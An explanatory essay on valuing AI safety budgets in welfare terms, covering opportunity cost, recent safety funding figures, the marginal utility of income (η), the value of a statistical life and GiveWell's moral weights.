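# Valuing AI safety spending in welfare terms when the alternative use of the money is uncertain

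## What does it mean to value a safety budget in welfare terms?

Governments, philanthropists and companies spend money on AI safety to lower the chance or severity of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The money pays for testing new AI models before release, research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and training people to do such work. Valuing this spending in welfare terms means estimating how much better off it makes people, in a unit such as years of healthy life or gains in income, and comparing that with what the same money would have done elsewhere.

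The size of the budget settles neither matter. A hundred million dollars of research costs the same whether it prevents a disaster or is never used. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from a large philanthropic funder, reports the organisation's grants in dollars but treats the dollars only as a proxy for the number of good opportunities its staff are finding. A project can also be worthwhile and still be the wrong use of the money. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants the money for its most important bets.

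Welfare here means how well people's lives go for them. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists and charity evaluators use stand-ins such as health, length of life and income, and they need exchange rates to put these on one scale. A safety budget changes the odds of events that may never happen, so its benefit is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the welfare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding the results. With a single possible catastrophe, the expected benefit is the fall in its probability times the welfare it would destroy. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives cost-effectiveness, or welfare per dollar. A budget can have a high expected value and still turn out to have changed nothing, either because the catastrophe would not have happened even without the spending or because it happened despite it.

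Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing the money could have bought, while the counterfactual use is what the money would in fact have paid for. For example, even if vaccines for a poor country were the best alternative to a safety programme, a ministry that dropped the programme might well spend the money on resurfacing a road.

### The basic equation

These pieces fit into one line:

**net value = B × (m_s − m_a)**

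B is the budget in dollars, m_s is the welfare each dollar of safety work produces, and m_a is the welfare each dollar would have produced in the alternative. The budget produces more welfare than its alternative when m_s is larger than m_a. B affects the size of the difference but not which use is better, unless returns change with scale.

Returns usually change with scale, so it matters which dollars m_s describes. Suppose the first ten million dollars of a budget hires the strongest researchers available and the last ten million goes to projects with weaker prospects. The budget's average return is then higher than the return on its final dollar. Judging the entire budget requires the average return for both the safety spending and the alternative, while someone deciding whether to add to the budget or trim it needs the return on the last dollars. The two comparisons can give opposite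 answers about the same programme.

Both terms also have to be in the same unit. The choice of unit matters little, because switching from healthy years to healthy days multiplies both terms by 365 and doesn't change the sign of the net value. But the sign can depend on the exchange rate between different goods. If the safety work mainly saves lives and the alternative mainly raises incomes, changing how much income counts as equal to a year of healthy life can turn a positive net value into a negative one.

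Because the equation is linear, the expected net value is B times the difference between the expected m_s and the expected m_a. An analyst who cares about expected value can therefore use an average when the alternative is uncertain. If a dollar of the forgone use was equally likely to have been worth 2 or 10 units of welfare, the analyst can enter 6. To find the probability that the safety budget was the better use, the analyst also needs to know the full distributions of m_s and m_a and whether the two move together.

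### Estimates, value judgements and missing facts

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public figures on what AI safety charities achieve, like those the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes for global health programmes. Trazzi's examples were that giving $10 million to some organisation would lower the risk of extinction from AI before 2035 by 0.01 to 0.1 percent, or would yield some range of quality-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life gained. Trazzi also hoped for a comparison with the most cost-effective charities on GiveWell's list.

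The requests need different inputs, although they look alike. The cut in extinction risk, the number of people a catastrophe would affect and the incomes they would lose all have true values to estimate, even if the estimates are poor. Turning the cut in risk into life years also requires value judgements about whether people who would otherwise never be born count, whether a benefit in a hundred years weighs as much as one today, and how to trade health against income. The comparison with GiveWell's charities supplies a value for m_a, but that value is right only for a donor who would otherwise have given to them.

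The replies to Trazzi explain why such figures are scarce. Michael Dickens, who builds models of this sort, said anyone could produce a very rough estimate, but only by making up numbers for highly uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) and used to work at GiveWell, said the field moves quickly. A research programme can go in and out of fashion within a few years, whereas one of the studies behind GiveWell's work took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also listed philosophical obstacles, including how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, a question in population ethics. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought the most workable format would be to fix a set of assumptions and then estimate what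 an extra million dollars does if they hold.

Nanda's format is useful because it keeps disputed values separate from disputed facts. Two people who disagree about future generations can still agree on how far a grant lowers a risk. But the format does not supply m_a, because an organisation's accounts show what it bought and not what it would have bought otherwise. Estimating the benefit raises a similar problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety work. Evaluators of health programmes can often estimate this with a trial that leaves some villages untreated, but there is no comparable world without AI safety research to serve as a control.

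### Three questions about the same money

The alternative use depends on where the money comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a case that specifies the alternatives. An AI company divides its computing capacity, or compute, among capability research, safety research, and services for customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their services now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better services.

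Safety compute can come from serving customers or from capability research, and its opportunity cost can differ depending on the source. Gan measures both costs in the discounted services that customers give up, and finds a threshold. If finishing the period of rapid development would raise customer services by more than this threshold, delay would sacrifice too much, so the safety compute should come from customers. Below the threshold, capability research should contribute too. In the baseline calibration, safety research that draws on customers' compute early in the period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger was lower. These percentages depend on assumptions about how safety research works, so they are not evidence of what real research achieves.

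Outside a model, people who ask whether AI safety spending is "worth it" may be asking any of three questions, each with its own m_a.

A country can ask whether to consume less and spend more on safety. The money comes out of households' ordinary spending, for instance through taxes, and m_a is the wellbeing people lose by consuming a little less. Economists have modelled this trade-off, and Gan cites Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). m_a is easier to estimate here than in the other two cases, because statistics on income and consumption exist. The estimate still requires an assumption about how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer.

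A donor who has already decided to give the money away instead chooses between safety and another cause. Coefficient Giving, for example, is expanding its AI grants while also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. For such a donor, m_a is the welfare per dollar of the best grant left unfunded, which may be a health programme in a very poor country. Safety spending then has to meet a much higher standard than if the alternative were consumption in a rich country, because a dollar does more for a poorer person.

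Another question is whether an existing budget did more good than whatever would have replaced it. In this case m_a refers to that replacement, which is often unknown, rather than to the best available alternative. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Without that decision, the money might have gone to another item in the same package, to a different department or to lower borrowing. Each of these uses has a different m_a, and readers can't tell from the announcement which one applies.

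Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose anti-malaria nets save more healthy years per dollar than safety research does. That is a strong reason for a donor choosing between the two to buy nets. It has little bearing on whether a rich country should tax itself slightly more to pay for safety research, and it does not show that a past safety budget was a waste if the money would otherwise have gone to office refurbishment. Likewise, a safety budget that did more good than the refurbishment would have done may still have been a poor choice for a donor who could have bought nets.

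### How large real budgets are

Philanthropic budgets have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Some of these commitments cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The amount committed in a year can therefore be much larger than the amount spent.

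Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). Pirate Wires (2026) reported the commitment in July, a month after the nonprofit's founding. According to Resolution, only $108 million of the grant is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the researchers need. The firm portion also includes a small sum for Resolution to pass on to other groups, so adding up every organisation's income would count that sum twice.

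The UK government's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the Treasury's new £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the institute's yearly funding is about $89 million. The Treasury stated the £120 million as a single sum with no yearly rate, so it can't be added to the £66 million to get an annual budget. The institute also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. That access has an opportunity cost too, because other researchers could have used the machines.

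Companies disclose less, and rarely in money. One exception is OpenAI's pledge of £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. For safety work inside a company, the best recent figure is a share of compute. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic proposed public measures of AI development, including how compute is divided, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

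Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI. Six percent of that is $600 million, which gives a rough ceiling. The real figure must be lower if the July week was typical, because the total also includes the compute that serves customers. Salaries would be an additional cost. Safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to the company, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share is a poor guide to the overall effort.

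Even B, then, takes some judgement, partly because we have to decide what counts. The OpenAI Foundation defines "AI Model Safety" as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research that prevents safety problems or catches them early. Nearly everyone would accept those items. But the foundation's pledge of at least $1 billion over a year, published in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, also covers curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs, so it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as safety spending. The British package includes £165 million for biosecurity, part of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Some of those threats may come from people misusing AI and others from nature, and only protection against AI misuse falls under the definition of AI safety spending.

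A budget of $100 million is realistic for a worked example. It is slightly more than a year of the AI Security Institute's funding, slightly less than the firm part of Resolution's grant, and about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Suppose a funder has spent this sum, B, on model testing, alignment research and training for new researchers. The value of m_s depends on how much the work lowered the risk of a catastrophe and how much welfare that catastrophe would have destroyed. If the funder kept no record of what it would otherwise have done with the money, the value of m_a could be that of a health programme, a tax cut or another grant to the same researchers from a different funder.

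## How much more is a dollar worth to a poor person than to a rich one?

If the funder in the worked example would otherwise have given its $100 million to very poor households, that use would have been worth far more than a tax cut of the same size in a rich country. How much more depends on how fast the marginal utility of income (the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more dollar) falls as people grow richer. Economists measure this with a number called η (eta), and they disagree about its value. Under the values in common use, an extra dollar is worth 100 to 10,000 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone living on $50,000.

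### From a utility function to a ratio

Most analysts start from the isoelastic utility function:

**u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)**

Here c is what a person consumes in a year and u is the resulting wellbeing. "Isoelastic" means that a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about η percent, whatever the starting point. With η = 0 an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, and a higher η makes its value fall faster as consumption rises. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm, log(c), instead. The formula approaches log(c) as η nears 1, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

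Marginal utility is the slope of this function, which is c^(−η). Dividing the slope at a low income y by the slope at a high income Y gives the relative value of a dollar:

**value to the poorer person ÷ value to the richer person = (Y/y)^η**

Charities often count benefits in income doublings, where one unit is doubling one person's consumption for one year. Doubling the consumption of someone who consumes c raises their utility by c^(1−η) times a factor that is the same for everyone. Doubling the poorer person's consumption is therefore worth (Y/y)^(η−1) times as much as doubling the richer person's. At η = 1 the exponent is zero, so all doublings count equally.

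| η | $1 at $500 a year, relative to $1 at $50,000 | Doubling a $500 income, relative to doubling a $50,000 income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.25 | about 320 | about 3 |
| 1.3 | about 400 | about 4 |
| 1.59 | about 1,500 | about 15 |
| 1.87 | about 5,500 | about 55 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

Suppose the $100 million would have gone in small sums to people living on $500 a year, and ignore delivery costs. At η = 1, it would have done as much good as $10 billion spread among people on $50,000. At 1.59 the equivalent is about $150 billion, and at 2 it is $1 trillion. If the money would instead have gone to people on $50,000, the equivalent is $100 million at any η. Uncertainty about η therefore matters mainly when the money might otherwise have gone to a poor country.

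### Why charitable funders use logarithms

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both treat utility as logarithmic. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* uses the logarithm because it fits economists' findings on wellbeing and keeps estimates consistent and fairly simple. Its unit of value, the $CG, is the benefit of $1 to someone earning $50,000, so $1 to someone earning $500 is worth about $CG 100. GiveWell (2025) effectively makes the same assumption by assigning a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, whatever their starting income.

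Nico, a researcher at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, points out that under log utility an analyst can equate a 10 percent income gain from a deworming programme in India with a 10 percent gain from cash transfers in Kenya without knowing what any of the recipients earn. With a higher η, the analyst would need income data for every programme and for regions within countries.

Karthik, who works at GiveWell but was giving a personal view in reply to Nico, suspects that people have another motive, which is to choose an η that fits the intuitions they first formed about trading health against income. Changing η would change how much income a year of life is worth, and he expects this to account for most of the effect on grants.

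### Evidence on η

Economists estimate η from several kinds of behaviour. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by HM Treasury, compares the British estimates, many of which come from an earlier study by Groom and Maddison.

One way to estimate η is from income tax rates. If a government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of wellbeing, η would equal ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate). For someone who pays 20 percent of their income in tax overall and 30 percent on the last pound, η would be 1.6. Groom and Maddison get about 1.5 from recent UK tax schedules, and about 1.57 from schedules going back to 1949. The method's weakness is that governments have concerns besides equal sacrifice when they set taxes, including raising revenue, keeping people working and bargaining with voters.

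Data on saving give a similar value for η. People whose marginal utility falls quickly dislike uneven consumption, so higher interest rates do little to make them postpone spending. Groom and Maddison estimate η at about 1.6 from UK interest rates and consumption. This estimate describes how people move their own money between years, and it is less clear whether it should be used to weigh one person's gain against another's.

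The same objection applies more strongly to insurance. A person with a higher η loses more wellbeing from a large loss and will pay to insure a larger share of their wealth. UK insurance data give an estimate of 2.19 for η, but how much insurance people buy also depends on contract terms, how much cash they have, and how well they understand the odds.

Life satisfaction surveys come closest to the question, since they ask people how their lives are going. In 2008, Layard and colleagues used a British household survey to estimate η at 1.32, with a confidence interval that includes 1. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) relied on a 2013 chart by Stevenson and Wolfers that puts several international surveys on one scale. On that chart, someone near the global poverty line would need at least 64 times their income, or six doublings, to double their reported satisfaction, so each doubling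 adds only a modest amount. But a straight line on such a chart implies η = 1 only if each point on the satisfaction scale stands for the same amount of wellbeing. If moving from 3 to 4 improves a life more than moving from 7 to 8, the true η is higher.

A commenter on Nico's post who had gone through this literature was unimpressed by it, and said that Stevenson and Wolfers never tested whether the line bends. They compared its slope among richer and poorer people and generally found it steeper among the rich, which would put η below 1. A paper that infers η from how much people work found an average of 0.71, with wide variation between datasets. The commenter still leaned towards a value above 1, mostly from intuition. Utility has a ceiling if η is above 1, but log utility has none. Log utility also makes doubling their money as good for someone with $100 million as for someone in poverty,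 which is hard to believe.

Pooling the British estimates gives 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The interval is this narrow only because the pooling treats saving, insurance, taxes and life satisfaction as measurements of one quantity. Freeman and Groom give more weight to social choices, life satisfaction and informed judgement, and recommend 1.25. In one survey of experts, the mean answer was 1.35 and the median was 1. In a survey of philosophers, the median was 1.25. Estimates based on how much aid rich countries give can fall below 1, although a small aid budget could equally mean that voters care less about foreigners.

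Freeman and Groom also describe a way to check a value of η against one's own moral views. In their test, someone carries money in a leaky bucket from one person to another who has half as much. At η = 1, the transfer does more good than harm as long as less than 50 percent leaks out. The limit is 58 percent at η = 1.25, 65 percent at 1.5, and 75 percent at 2. Most people can form an opinion about those limits, but the test is less useful for incomes of $50,000 and $500, where the limit is 99 percent at η = 1 and 99.99 percent at η = 2. Few people have intuitions that distinguish between these two, even though a dollar is worth 100 times as much to the poor person as to the rich one at η = 1, and 10,000 times as much at η = 2.

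The statistical evidence has the same difficulty, because British taxpayers' incomes mostly differ by much less than a factor of 100. If one person earns twice as much as another, raising η from 1 to 1.5 means a dollar is worth 2.8 times as much to the poorer person instead of 2 times. For the hundredfold gap, it is worth 1,000 times as much instead of 100. Estimates from within one rich country can be good enough for that country's own policies and still leave a tenfold uncertainty about the value of giving the money away abroad.

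### What the British government uses

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, sets a group's welfare weight at:

**(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3**

Officials first adjust the incomes for household size. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so £100 to that group counts as about £250. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted result too. They normally calculate social value for the UK as a whole, so an appraisal of the AI Security Institute's budget would compare it with other benefits to British residents, and the hundredfold income gap would not enter the calculation.

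HM Treasury uses a different η to compare people today with richer people in the future. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom's non-binding advice is that the Treasury replace both of the values it uses with 1.25, though they consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. They accept that inequality between people and inequality over time are different concepts, but defend using one value for both as a simplification.

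Some analysts outside government use higher values. Charles Jones's model of how much a country should pay to reduce AI risk uses 2. CEARCH, a charity research group, said in its reply to Nico that it uses 1 for most of its work but 1.26 when it estimates what a government would otherwise have done with money that a campaign redirects. That task is close to valuing an unknown alternative use. At 1.26, a dollar is worth about 330 times as much at an income of $500 as at $50,000.

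### Two values of η in one model

Founders Pledge discovered that it, too, was using two values of η. Nico reported that it assumed η = 1 when comparing people or programmes and at least 1.59 when comparing benefits over time. The second value was implicit in a discount rate that came from GiveWell.

GiveWell (2020) built its discount rate of 4 percent a year from three parts. The first, 1.4 percentage points, allows for the chance that an unforeseen change wipes out the expected benefits. The second, 1.7 points, reflects rising incomes and assumes that consumption grows 3 percent a year and that η is 1.59. The third, 0.9 points, is for benefits such as better nutrition and lower stress, which can compound if people get the money sooner. Nico guesses, without much confidence, that this third part also reflects the greater value of money to poorer people. If so, the implied η is 1.87.

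The value of an income doubling is proportional to c^(1−η), so when consumption c grows by 3 percent a year, that value changes by a factor of 1.03^(1−η) each year. It falls by about 1.7 percent a year at η = 1.59 and about 2.5 percent at η = 1.87, and stays constant at η = 1. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* had already recommended using a single η throughout.

GiveWell applies its 4 percent discount rate to percentage gains in consumption. A fixed gain in dollars loses value faster, because each year it is a smaller percentage of a growing income. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, note that the equivalent rate for dollar gains is over 7 percent. Two charities that both report using 4 percent may therefore be discounting very differently, if one applies the rate to percentage gains and the other to dollar gains.

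Nico illustrates the mismatch with Unlimit Health, a deworming charity that works in Madagascar, where average income is about $500, and Côte d'Ivoire, where it is about $2,500. In the model, incomes in Madagascar roughly quadruple over 48 years, and doubling an income at the end of that period is worth about a third as much as doubling one today, solely because people will be richer. By that logic, doubling a $2,500 income in Madagascar is worth about 30 percent as much as doubling a $500 income there. But if the person earning $2,500 lives in Côte d'Ivoire, the model gives the two doublings equal value.

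Nico argued that using a higher η within one person's life than between people can lead an analyst to favour the rich. For example, if A, B and C have incomes of 5, 10 and 10, and η = 1 between people, then A's first doubling, from 5 to 10, is worth as much as B's or C's, from 10 to 20. A's second doubling is worth less than the first, because η is higher within one life. Doubling A's income twice is therefore worth less than doubling B's and C's once each. But A's second doubling has to be worth the same as B's, since both go from 10 to 20, so A's first doubling must be worth less than C's, even though A is poorer.

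Karthik replied that the same premises can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If two doublings of C's income, from 10 to 20 and then to 40, are compared with one doubling each for A and B, the poorer person's doubling is worth more. Premises that support both rankings are incoherent, but they don't systematically favour the rich. Nico agreed and changed the post to say that the mismatch "can lead" to favouring richer people. Nico still thought this would happen in practice, for example when a second year of benefits in Madagascar counts for less than a first year in Kenya, where incomes are higher. Karthik saw this as a preference for earlier benefits, and thought discounting future gains was a rough but practical way to correct log utility for overvaluing income growth among richer people.

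Removing the mismatch would change which programmes look best. With η = 1 everywhere, the discount rate falls to 1.4 percent and Unlimit Health's rating rises from 12.1 to 23.2. With η = 1.87 everywhere, Unlimit's work in Madagascar becomes 6.8 times as cost-effective as its work in Côte d'Ivoire, up from 2.3 times. Doubling an income in Malawi is then worth about 75 times as much as doubling one in the United States.

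The same problem affects estimates of the value of safety spending, because much of the benefit would come years later. Suppose an analyst counts income doublings equally across countries but discounts them by 2.6 percent a year for growth. Protecting a given percentage of income 30 years from now would then count for less than half as much as protecting the same percentage today, on the grounds that people will be richer. But a programme for people who are poor today would get no extra weight for their poverty. Using a higher η consistently would add that weight, and using η = 1 consistently would remove the discount. Either approach is defensible, but an analyst who mixes them can't tell how much of the answer comes from the inconsistency.

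### Does log utility undervalue cash for the very poor?

Whatever the value of η, the logarithm and the general isoelastic function both take a single input, total spending adjusted by a price index. *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (Ligon and Woolley, 2022) objects that this input is enough to measure welfare only if people at every income divide their spending in the same proportions. In fact, the share spent on food falls as households get richer, as economists have known since the nineteenth century. When food prices rise, poor households therefore lose more than an average price index would show.

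To see how much this matters, Ligon and Woolley went back to an experiment in Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave cash to randomly chosen households and researchers recorded spending in 40 categories. A household that spends sensibly gets the same benefit from the last shilling it puts into each good, so how it divides its budget is evidence of how much it needs another shilling. Ligon and Woolley used this to estimate each household's marginal utility directly, without assuming that utility is logarithmic.

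The cash had raised total consumption by about 18 percent. If utility were logarithmic, Ligon and Woolley's welfare measure would have risen by the same amount, but it rose by 47 percent. They conclude that GiveWell should value cash transfers at 2.6 times its figure. Their estimates are close to logarithmic utility for better-off households in the sample but diverge from it among the poorest. A programme that GiveWell rated as ten times as good as cash, and that did not raise the consumption of the very poor, would then be rated as 3.8 times as good.

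The spending data are good evidence that the logarithm of total spending does not correctly describe these households, but weaker evidence for the figure of 2.6. Ligon and Woolley acknowledge that many measures of marginal utility fit the same purchases equally well, and that they chose the simplest one comparable to GiveWell's. A different choice would have given a different multiplier. If their figure carried over to the comparison with someone on $50,000, a dollar would be worth 260 times as much to someone on $500, rather than 100 times. This is about what an η of 1.2 implies. That value is well within the existing disagreement about η, so the figure makes the low end of the range less plausible without raising the high end.

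### What η leaves out

The isoelastic function assumes that a person's wellbeing depends only on their own consumption. If people also compare themselves with others, a raise for one person benefits that person more than the same raise for everybody would, but part of the gain is offset by a loss to their neighbours. It could then be reasonable to use one η for comparisons between people and another for comparisons over time. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey made the related point that comparing people at one date gives different results from studying what happens when incomes rise generally. Nico considered this defence of using two values but still preferred one, because using two creates contradictions.

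A cash transfer can affect neighbours' finances as well as their status, because recipients spend some of the money locally, which may raise other people's earnings or the prices they pay. If every dollar transferred added 50 cents to the incomes of equally poor neighbours, the transfer would be worth 1.5 times as much at any η. The size of this effect can't be derived from the utility function and has to be estimated from studies of whole villages.

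Price levels matter too, except at η = 1. Suppose goods cost a third as much where the person on $500 lives. Their real consumption is then $1,500 at rich-country prices, but an extra dollar also buys three times as much. With log utility (η = 1), the two effects cancel and the ratio stays at 100. At η = 1.59, the ratio drops from about 1,500 to about 800. Anyone using a high η should therefore say whether the incomes are adjusted for local prices.

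The ratios in the table also apply only to small sums per person. If the $100 million went to 10 million people as $10 each, the first dollar and the last would be worth almost the same to each recipient. If it went to 200,000 people as $500 each, it would double their incomes for a year, and the later dollars would be worth less than the early ones. The average dollar would then be worth 69 times as much as a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 at η = 1, and 5,000 times as much at η = 2, compared with 100 and 10,000 in the table.

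A higher η raises the value of giving money to the poor, but it also raises the value of preventing a disaster, and therefore the value of the safety budget itself. Someone whose income falls from $50,000 to $25,000 in a catastrophe loses $25,000 in cash. Measured by what a dollar was worth to them before the fall, the lost wellbeing is equal to about $35,000 at η = 1 and $50,000 at η = 2.

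## How are lives, health and income put on one scale?

An analyst can use η alone to value a catastrophe that halves incomes, but not one that also kills people. Comparing incomes requires only the slope of the utility curve, which gives the value of one more dollar. The loss from a death depends on the curve's height, which measures how much better it is to be alive than dead.

### Why deaths need the level of utility

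The height depends on a constant, ū, which the formula for income comparisons could leave out:

**u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)**

ū cancels out when we compare someone's utility before and after a change in income, but someone who dies loses all of u(c), including ū. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero, so life is better than death only if u(c) is positive. At η = 2, the income term in u(c) is −1/c, which is negative at every income, so without ū every life would rank below death.

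Nobody can observe ū, but people reveal something about it when they pay to avoid small risks. Suppose someone will survive the year with probability s and cares only about their own wellbeing, so their expected utility is s × u(c). Raising s by a small amount ds is worth u(c) × ds to them. Paying dc dollars for it costs them s × u′(c) × dc, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of income. At the most they would pay, the two are equal, so dc/ds = u(c) / (s × u′(c)). For most people s is close to 1, which leaves:

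**VSL = u(c) / u′(c)**

This is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If u(c) covers one year, the formula gives the value of a year of life. To value the rest of a life, the analyst replaces u(c) with the total utility of the remaining years. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (Hammitt, 2020) uses a more general version that also allows for the satisfaction of leaving money to heirs.

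Jones chooses ū to match a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average American consumption of $40,000. If consumption is measured in multiples of that average, ū must be 6 when η = 1 and 7 when η = 2.

These calibrations are set to fit Americans, but they give very different values for poor people. For someone consuming $400 a year, the log version values a year of life at 1.4 years' consumption. The version with η = 2 gives a negative value for anyone consuming less than about $5,700, so it counts their lives as worse than death. The problem doesn't arise for the average Americans to whom Jones applies the model, but using it to value deaths worldwide would give absurd results.

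### How economists estimate the VSL

Wage studies compare pay in similar jobs with different death rates. Suppose 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year for accepting an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of being killed. Together they receive an extra $10 million, and one more of them is expected to die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million, although no worker has agreed to die for that sum. This method assumes that workers know the risks of their jobs. Survey studies instead ask people what they would pay for a safer product or a medicine, which assumes that people can predict their own choices.

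American agencies mostly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. But agencies don't always put a dollar value on deaths. According to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped doing so for the harm to health from fine particles and ozone. Leaving those deaths out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

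The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes what people would pay to reduce small risks, and multiplying it by a large risk overstates what they can pay. Hammitt calculates that someone with $60,000 of wealth and a VSL of $10 million would pay $990 to cut this year's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and a little over $9,000 to cut it by 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 100, the model gives about $48,000, less than half the $100,000 that simple multiplication gives, and Hammitt finds even that implausible for a household with ordinary bills. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) opens with the simple multiplication, valuing the avoidance of a 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person. Its full model accounts for each remaining dollar becoming more valuable as people spend more on safety.

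### The price of a healthy year

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same for every death unless the analyst adjusts it for age, and it omits illness. Health economists therefore often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Saving someone who goes on to live ten more years averts ten DALYs, and preventing ten years of a condition 20 percent as bad as death averts two.

Counting the years of life lost to a death requires a judgement about how long the person would otherwise have lived. National life tables give 68 years for a Kenyan child under five who dies of malaria. The Global Burden of Disease project, which applies one ideal lifespan to everybody, gives more than 84. Open Philanthropy adopted 51 in 2021 to stay consistent with GiveWell. Replacing 51 with 84 would raise the value of saving the child by about 65 percent.

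Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at $CG 100,000, the same value it gives to raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. In most of the studies it consulted, people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000.

Open Philanthropy valued a year of life at $50,000 until 2021, when it doubled the figure. One of its staff recalled thinking that a much higher figure would put more value at stake than there were resources in the economy, but later decided this was no objection. The evidence for the change included studies in rich countries, which tend to value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 years' income. Estimates from poorer countries range from 0.62 years' income in rural Bangladesh to about 7 in a Chinese study, and Stevenson and Wolfers's life satisfaction chart suggests about 4. Open Philanthropy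 chose 2, partly to stay close to GiveWell's 1.6, and admitted that any particular choice seemed "fairly arbitrary".

### GiveWell's units

GiveWell (2025) assigns every outcome a moral weight equal to the number of income doublings it is worth. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both use log utility, under which one doubling is worth $50,000 × ln 2, or about $CG 35,000.

| Outcome | GiveWell's units | Value in $CG |
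|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | about 35,000 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 | 100,000 |
| Averting an adult's death | 86 at age 40 | about 3.2 million |
| Averting a young child's death | 127 at ages 1 to 4 | about 5.1 million |

The $CG values for deaths are based on Open Philanthropy's 2021 figures of 32 DALYs for an adult's death and 51 for a young child's. Coefficient Giving gives a year of health about 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does.

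GiveWell compares programmes with the cost of doubling, for one year, the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day. A dollar spent this way produces about 0.003 of these doublings, so each one costs roughly $330. This is less than the roughly $785 the person consumes in a year, because the $2.15 is adjusted for purchasing power and a dollar buys more in a poor country.

GiveWell used to compare programmes against a benchmark of GiveDirectly's cash transfers. According to its September 2026 update, new research led it to rate those transfers three to four times as highly as before. Keeping them as the benchmark would have cut every other programme's score by the same factor, so in November 2025 GiveWell redefined the benchmark to count only the recipients' extra consumption, which kept its value almost unchanged. Older ratings in multiples of "cash" can therefore still be compared with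 new ones and with the current funding bar of 6x. GiveDirectly itself now scores 3x to 4x.

Suppose a charity can avert a young child's death for $5,000. In GiveWell's units, that is 127 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.025 units per dollar, which is 8.5x the benchmark. In $CG, the same result is 5.1 million ÷ 5,000, or about 1,000x.

### Asking the people concerned

GiveWell's weights were at first a compromise among its staff, who in early 2019 valued preventing a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. It then hired the research organisation IDinsight to survey people as poor as those its charities serve. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the interviews with about 1,820 people in Kenya and Ghana.

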